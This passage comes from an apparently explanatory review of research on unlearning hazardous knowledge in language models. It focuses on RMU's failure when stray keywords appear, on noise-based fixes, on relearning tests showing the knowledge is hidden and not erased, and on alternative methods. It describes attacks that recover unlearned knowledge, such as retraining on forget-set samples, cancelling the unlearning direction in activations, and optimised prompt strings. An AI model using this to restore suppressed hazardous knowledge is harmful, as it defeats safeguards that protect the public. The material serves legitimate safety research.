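As a side effect, RNA lowers the RMU model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by at most two points. When Huu-Tien and colleagues attacked the prompts with misspellings, synonyms and optimised strings, RNA helped some unlearned models and hurt others.

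The comparison with weight decay and dropout somewhat favours RNA. Huu-Tien and colleagues tried ten noise scales for each representation misdirection method and fourteen for each preference-based method, and report the best, but they tried only one setting each for weight decay and dropout. The search matters because accuracy on perturbed MMLU falls again when there is too much noise, whereas Theorem 2 predicts only that the benefit levels off as $\nu$ grows. They acknowledge that such a search would take a lot of compute on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and they tested RNA only on models with seven or eight billion.

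The five-point gain for RMU on Zephyr is also within the range of differences between laboratories. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, a paper that proposes a different unlearning method, reran perturbed MMLU on Zephyr with plain RMU. It averaged 52.6% over ten random seeds, slightly more than the 52.3% that Huu-Tien and colleagues reached with RNA. The two tests aren't identical, since the untreated Zephyr also scored a little higher in the *RA²* version, at 61.1%. But without repeated runs of both plain RMU and RMU with RNA, it's hard to credit the five points to the added noise.

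### Other keywords

Those scores all come from inserting a single keyword. Huu-Tien and colleagues also inserted phrases of two, four, eight and sixteen words from the forget set into MMLU questions. They chose the phrases closest in meaning to the documents that contain them.

RNA stops helping RMU when the test uses phrases instead of one famous virus name. The score falls from 52.7% to 52.1% with two-word phrases, from 48.3% to 47.5% with four words, from 44.6% to 42.8% with eight and from 41.8% to 41.4% with sixteen. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but the score falls at all four lengths. The phrases are the more realistic test because nobody can list in advance the wording users will choose.

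Other methods keep more of the benefit. DPO+MSE gains 19.6 to 29.5 points at every phrase length. NPO+KL gains 22.9 points with two-word phrases but only 7.0 with sixteen-word phrases, and RSV's gain falls from 3.4 points to 0.5. RNA thus helps least with RMU, the method whose keyword failure is best documented.

In this experiment, the RMU models with and without RNA have identical scores on WMDP (28.7%) and MMLU (57.0%). In the main experiment, the same noise scale raised WMDP accuracy by 1.6 points, so the two experiments can hardly have used the same trained models. The RNA model in this experiment had unlearned as much as plain RMU and was no more robust.

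### Whether the noise just weakens the unlearning

With dropout, the NPO+MSE model is robust to forget keywords because it has unlearned almost nothing. Its WMDP accuracy is 51.9%, against 54.4% before unlearning. Its score in the table of repairs is 58.7%, almost the same as the untreated Zephyr's and higher than RNA reaches with any method.

RNA could be a milder case of the same thing. Huu-Tien and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Noise makes the gradients bigger without making them more informative, so Adam takes smaller steps in every useful direction, including the one that scrambles forget-set text. The retain half of the RMU loss has a weight of 1,200, so its noise has a large effect on the gradients. After 500 steps, the model may simply have changed less from the original.

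If so, a developer could get the same result by lowering RMU's coefficient $c$. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Huu-Tien and colleagues present as a failure of RNA. They ran RMU at six values of $c$ on the news part of *MUSE*, using a Llama-2 model trained on its articles. The scores measure how closely the wording of the model's answers matches the correct ones. In the last column, forget-set questions come before the retain question in the prompt.

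| RMU on MUSE News | Forget questions | Retain questions | Retain questions with forget material |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 130$, no noise | 56.2 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| $c = 140$, no noise | 43.2 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| $c = 150$, no noise | 13.7 | 18.0 | 18.7 |
| $c = 150$, RNA with $\nu = 0.001$ | 48.6 | 43.5 | 37.8 |
| $c = 150$, RNA with $\nu = 0.003$ | 53.9 | 51.0 | 45.3 |

At $c = 150$, plain RMU severely damages the model. RNA repairs it but also brings back most of the forgotten knowledge. With the larger amount of noise, the model scores within about two points of plain RMU at $c = 130$ on all three measures. In this experiment, adding noise had much the same effect as choosing a smaller $c$.

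At lower values of $c$, RMU had barely removed anything, and RNA made little difference. RNA also made little difference with NPO+KL, which left most of the news knowledge in place at all seven settings tested. There, RNA changed the score on retain questions with forget material by between −2.3 and +1.0 points. Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that RNA doesn't help when unlearning is badly calibrated, and that large amounts of noise may restore both kinds of knowledge. The table suggests, though, that RNA works by restoring both kinds of knowledge.

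*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a separate evaluation, fits that reading. It sorts unlearned models into classes by where the damage falls, for instance on the forgotten subject or mostly elsewhere. On WMDP, all 32 combinations of method and model landed in the same class with and without RNA, although the noise sometimes changed the strength of the effect substantially. The College Biology scores also fit, as RNA raises the RMU version of Llama-3-8B from 34.7% to 60.4% on unaltered questions, while its WMDP accuracy rises by 3.2 points.

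Some results on WMDP suggest that RNA's gains don't come only from weaker forgetting. Adaptive RMU with dropout scores 29.4% on WMDP and 40.4% on perturbed MMLU, while with RNA it scores 30.0% and 56.6%. If both models forgot about equally much, something else must explain the 16-point gap on perturbed MMLU. On Mistral-7B, RNA raised RMU's score on perturbed MMLU by 15 points without changing its WMDP accuracy.

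WMDP accuracy is a coarse measure of how much a model has forgotten. Once a model is close to guessing, its score can hardly fall further, whether the knowledge is slightly or severely disrupted. A fairer comparison would train plain RMU at several smaller values of $c$ and check whether any matches RNA on both WMDP and perturbed MMLU. Huu-Tien and colleagues already had most of the necessary models from their test of different values of $c$.

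Relearning is a more sensitive test of forgetting, because it measures how much training brings the knowledge back. Huu-Tien and colleagues trained their models on between 5 and 1,000 samples from the forget sets, and the models with RNA recovered faster. RNA models also generally regained more WMDP accuracy after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, although they stayed well below the original model. Huu-Tien and colleagues attribute this to the smoother loss surface, which would make any further learning easier. Weaker forgetting would produce the same result and is the simpler explanation. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats the claim that RNA improves robustness while preserving forgetting, but RNA preserves forgetting only to within a few points on WMDP and doesn't preserve it under relearning.

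RNA had no consistent effect on attacks that need no retraining on the forgotten subject. An attacker with access to the weights can estimate the direction in which unlearning pushed the model's activations and then cancel it. This brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions back to 64.0% for plain RMU, almost the original 64.5%, but only to 59.4% with RNA. Putting an optimised string in front of each question worked better against the model with RNA, reaching 42.8%, compared with 30.9% for plain RMU.

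## What the failure says about unlearning hazardous knowledge

Even completely fixing the keyword failure would not show what RMU does to the knowledge it targets. Researchers have drawn different lessons from failures like this one. Some blame the benchmarks, some conclude that RMU hides knowledge instead of erasing it, and others keep the approach but redesign the forgetting step.

### Benchmarks that keep forgotten and retained material apart

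Thaker and colleagues treat the keyword swap as one example of a wider problem with unlearning benchmarks. A typical benchmark has one list of questions about the forgotten subject and a separate list about everything else. A method can do well on both by learning to tell the lists apart and failing on any question that resembles the first list, but real questions often combine the forgotten subject with others. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this two-list design.

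They also showed that a simple filter can score well on unlearning benchmarks without removing any knowledge from the model. On TOFU, the set of invented authors, they wrote a filter that substitutes a refusal whenever a forgotten author's name appears in the question or answer. It handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions and all of the retain questions correctly. For WMDP, they trained a simple classifier on half of the test questions. On the other half, the guarded model scored 31.7% in biology, about the same as RMU, but did much worse than RMU in cybersecurity. The classifier inside ECO, a published unlearning method, relied on the word "college" in the line that introduces each MMLU question. Without that line, its accuracy fell to 37%.

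On this view, RMU has a classifier of its own spread through its weights, and a stray keyword sets off a false alarm.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), who also wrote *SEPS*, built a benchmark called DUSK in which the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in its own style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes twelve who appear nowhere else. The researchers train Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then have it unlearn one. The model should forget the twelve professors found only in that document and keep the sixty that the others also describe. The dataset is small enough that they could also train the ideal comparison, a model that never saw the forgotten document. Apart from the last column, the scores measure how closely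 the wording of the answers matches the correct ones.

| Model | Only in the forgotten document | In all five documents | Only in the other documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| After RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| After NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |

RMU removed the least target knowledge of the nine methods compared, but its score on the shared professors still fell by a quarter. Its scores on the general tests barely changed, as Thaker and colleagues would expect.

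The size of the loss partly reflects the set-up. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on the other documents fell below 70, so every method shows damage there. RMU lost about 25 points both on the shared professors and on those the forgotten document never mentioned, so its damage was broad and the overlap doesn't seem to have made it worse.

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) set an easier task. They unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors from two models, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B, then put the correct answer in the prompt with each question. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 1. The models unlearned with NPO scored 0.81 (Gemma) and 0.84 (Qwen), while those unlearned with RMU scored 0.00 and 0.05. The sample replies from the RMU models are strings of repeated word fragments. On material outside the forget set, the RMU models did about as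 well as the NPO models.

A model trained without any text about an author could still copy the author's name from the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain RMU's score. RMU has damaged the model's ability to read text about the forgotten subject, whether or not it has also removed the knowledge.

### Whether RMU hides knowledge or erases it

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should give no clue to which year is right. Write $\theta$ for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the correct answer. The condition is

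$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, so if the model can answer those questions again, the facts were still in its weights and the retraining only restored its ability to use them. As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned one of their fact sets, a list of random birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2%, not far above guessing.

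They ran the test on Llama-3-8B with RMU and two other methods. For facts from the model's original training, including WMDP questions, the unlearned models' accuracy on held-out facts after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. Accuracy also recovered when they applied RMU strongly enough to lower the score on retained material to 25%. The RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released also regained most of its lost accuracy.

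The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, the unlearned one would score about 53%, which still restores roughly 79% of the original's margin above guessing.

The result was different for the random birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training just before the unlearning. The recovery rate stayed below 35% with the two other methods, so they may really have erased the birthdays, but it was high again with RMU. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is, and their warning applies to TOFU and DUSK.

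Later work also suggests that RMU hides knowledge rather than erasing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeats the test and reports that relearning raised held-out accuracy from 28.7% to 54.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and from 33.0% to 64.3% on questions about the years of events. After two changes to the training that alter the directions in which unlearning pushes the model, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 43.3% on the cybersecurity questions and from 31.7% to 33.7% on the questions about years. Hiding knowledge may therefore be a flaw of RMU in its current form, and a modified version might erase more.

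*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar test on 18 concepts, in which a standard hardening technique changed RMU's accuracy after retraining by only about one point. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), which tracks knowledge neuron by neuron in simpler models, offers a possible reason for such recoveries. Even training on unrelated material moved those models' weights back along the path the erasure had taken.

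In general, people with access to the weights can recover most of the accuracy that RMU removes.

Deeb and Roger's test can prove that an unlearning method only hid knowledge, but passing it doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because retraining on some facts wouldn't restore the others. The test also needs separate facts, so it doesn't cover skills such as programming.

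### The case for keeping the approach

Deeb and Roger accept that making hazardous knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety, although they think erasing it gives a better guarantee. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that RMU generally preserved the model's abilities better than LLMU, an earlier method. For example, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* that, on Zephyr, LLMU left WMDP accuracy at 49.5% and cut MMLU to 44.7%, while RMU brought WMDP down to 28.4% and kept MMLU at 56.9%.

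Chen and colleagues propose a variant, SRMU, that is meant to disturb only the features tied to the forgotten subject. It compares the average activity of each feature on forget-set and retain-set text and gives each feature an importance between 0 and 1. RMU's target $c\,u$ then becomes

$$c\,(V \odot I)$$

where $V$ is a random list of plus and minus ones, $I$ is the list of importances and $\odot$ multiplies them feature by feature.

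As written, SRMU is less selective than it sounds, because a feature of importance 0 gets a target of 0. On forget-set text, the loss therefore pulls that feature towards zero instead of leaving it where it was. To spare such features, the target would have to include their original values. With ordinary retain text, SRMU differs from RMU by only 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.2 on WMDP. Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage when the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set, so the harmless text contains many forget-set words. Training on such text could plausibly help with stray keywords, but they measure the results with WMDP and MMLU, neither of which detects the failure.

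Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk changed the aim of the forgetting step. Their method, PINT (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, makes the hidden representation uninformative about the next token. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K H L H)$$

over $m$ positions in forget-set text. $K$ records how similar each pair of representations is, $L$ records which pairs have the same next token, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is large when similar representations go with the same next token, and zero when there is no such link.

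RMU also breaks the link, but it does so by sending every representation to the same point. Suppose the model has to forget that an author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the upper layers receive the same vector for both parents and must give the same answer for each. PINT lets the representations differ, so the model can make up a separate job for each parent, much as a model that had never read about them would.

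Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with RMU on 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major. The methods were meant to remove the models' knowledge of 256 people's occupations but keep their knowledge of the same people's majors. Both methods brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing. Accuracy on the majors was 97% with PINT, but with RMU it fell from 99% to 19%, even after a search over layers and settings.

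This is close to a keyword test, because a person's name appears in both the forget questions and the retain questions. RMU failed even though the retain set contained the same names as the forget set, which suggests that adding keywords to the retain set may not be enough to repair it. However, the main evaluations of PINT do not include a stray keyword in an unrelated question.

Peng and colleagues kept RMU's forgetting step and added a third term to the loss. The model is given forget-set questions with the answer supplied, and the term keeps its output probabilities close to the original model's. RMU's score with the answer in the prompt rose from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma and from 0.05 to 0.97 on Qwen, while its score without the answer stayed at 0.01. The new term trains the model on forget-set words in a setting where it should behave normally, so it might reduce the keyword failure. But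 the model might instead learn to behave normally only when the prompt contains a reference passage. A keyword swap would distinguish the two, but their main experiments do not include one.

Ling and colleagues tested their design, *RA²*, with stray keywords. It moves each forget-set representation towards the nearest representations of retain-set text, so the upper layers receive input they can process. On Zephyr, *RA²* scored 56.6% on MMLU and 56.9% on perturbed MMLU, so the keyword did not lower its score, whereas RMU lost about four points. WMDP accuracy was slightly higher than with RMU, at about 29.5% against 27.6%. Placing a complete WMDP question before the harmless one still reduced *RA²*'s accuracy to 42.2%, compared with 55.9% for the untreated model and 29.5% for RMU.

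Reversing the direction at the same strength pushed the representations away from retain-set text. WMDP and MMLU accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, but perturbed MMLU accuracy fell from 57.2% to 24.9%. Since the model forgot nearly the same amount, whether a keyword breaks it seems to depend on where the representations end up.

### Whether a provider should accept the damage

A provider could also keep RMU as it is and accept the loss of accuracy. Helping one person misuse virology could do far more harm than giving many wrong answers to exam questions, and by that reasoning a virology score no better than guessing is acceptable.

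Much of the damage falls on people who ask about biology for ordinary reasons, and it reaches well beyond virology. Ling and colleagues asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green, after a note saying that the question came from a biosecurity review and requested no operational instructions. The model replied, "This is a saaaa". When they asked in the same way which blood cells carry oxygen, it began a sentence about a group of people and some accidents in 2019. These examples are hand-picked, but no provider would want to block such questions. Readers can at least see that garbled text is wrong, whereas a wrong letter on a multiple-choice question looks like any other answer. If the model openly refused, a student or a nurse would know to look elsewhere.

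Whether RMU is worth its side effects also depends on who holds the weights. If the provider publishes them, a determined attacker can undo much of the unlearning, while honest users who download the model are left with one that breaks on some harmless questions. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, users can't retrain it, so the hazardous knowledge stays better hidden. But the provider can then screen questions and answers with a separate filter, which leaves the model's knowledge of biology intact. Filters make mistakes too, but the provider can correct them without retraining the model. RMU makes the most sense as an extra layer behind a filter, or as an obstacle to people who lack the skill to undo it.

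### Why a keyword failure doesn't prove hidden knowledge

RMU probably blocks access to hazardous knowledge without removing it, but the keyword test doesn't support that conclusion. The fact that one word can set off the damage doesn't mean the knowledge is still there.

If RMU were applied with the usual forget set to a model that never learned any virology, the model could still learn to react to virology words, because the loss would be the same. Peng and colleagues found something similar in real models. RMU models failed when the prompt contained the answer, so they can fail on questions that need no stored knowledge.

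A model can also retain hidden knowledge without being so brittle. Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so unlearning never changed the layers that had learned them. The model was fairly selective, scoring 35% on the people it was supposed to forget and 82% on other people from the same list. Retraining quickly raised the 35% to 83%.

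Comparing methods also suggests that brittleness is a poor sign of hidden knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's test, RMU and a version of gradient ascent both left most of the original knowledge recoverable, but in BLUR, keywords broke RMU and not gradient ascent. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings were different.

A keyword failure shows that the model reacts to surface cues, which counts against any claim that unlearning removed the targeted knowledge and left the rest intact. It also gives a developer good reason to run a test like Deeb and Roger's. The evidence that RMU hides knowledge comes from that test and its replications.

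### The missing control

Studies of the keyword failure compare the unlearned model with the original, which has learned what SARS-CoV-2 is and can rule it out as an answer. A model trained from scratch without the forget set might also lose a little accuracy when the unfamiliar term appears. That loss would be a normal result of missing knowledge, and only a drop beyond it would be a side effect of the unlearning method.

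Controls of this kind exist for invented facts. In DUSK, the model that never saw the forgotten document scored 98.3 on the shared professors, so forgetting the rest of the document didn't require forgetting those professors. Thaker and colleagues give an example from TOFU in which one prompt asks about two authors. The model trained without the forgotten author made up an answer about that author and answered correctly about the other. The comparison did not include RMU.

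Deep Ignorance made the control possible for hazardous biology by training one model on text without dual-use biology and a matching model on unfiltered text. Ling and colleagues used this pair as a reference for 3,000 MMLU questions, each with a WMDP question in front. *RA²* came closest to the pair among the unlearning methods. However, they show this only on a two-dimensional map of answer probabilities, which can distort distances. A whole hazardous question is also a much stronger disturbance than a stray word.

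A better experiment would apply RMU to both models in the pair and run the keyword swap on all four versions. The filtered model without RMU would show how much accuracy drops simply because a term is unfamiliar. If RMU also made the filtered model break on keywords, that would show the failure can occur without hidden knowledge.
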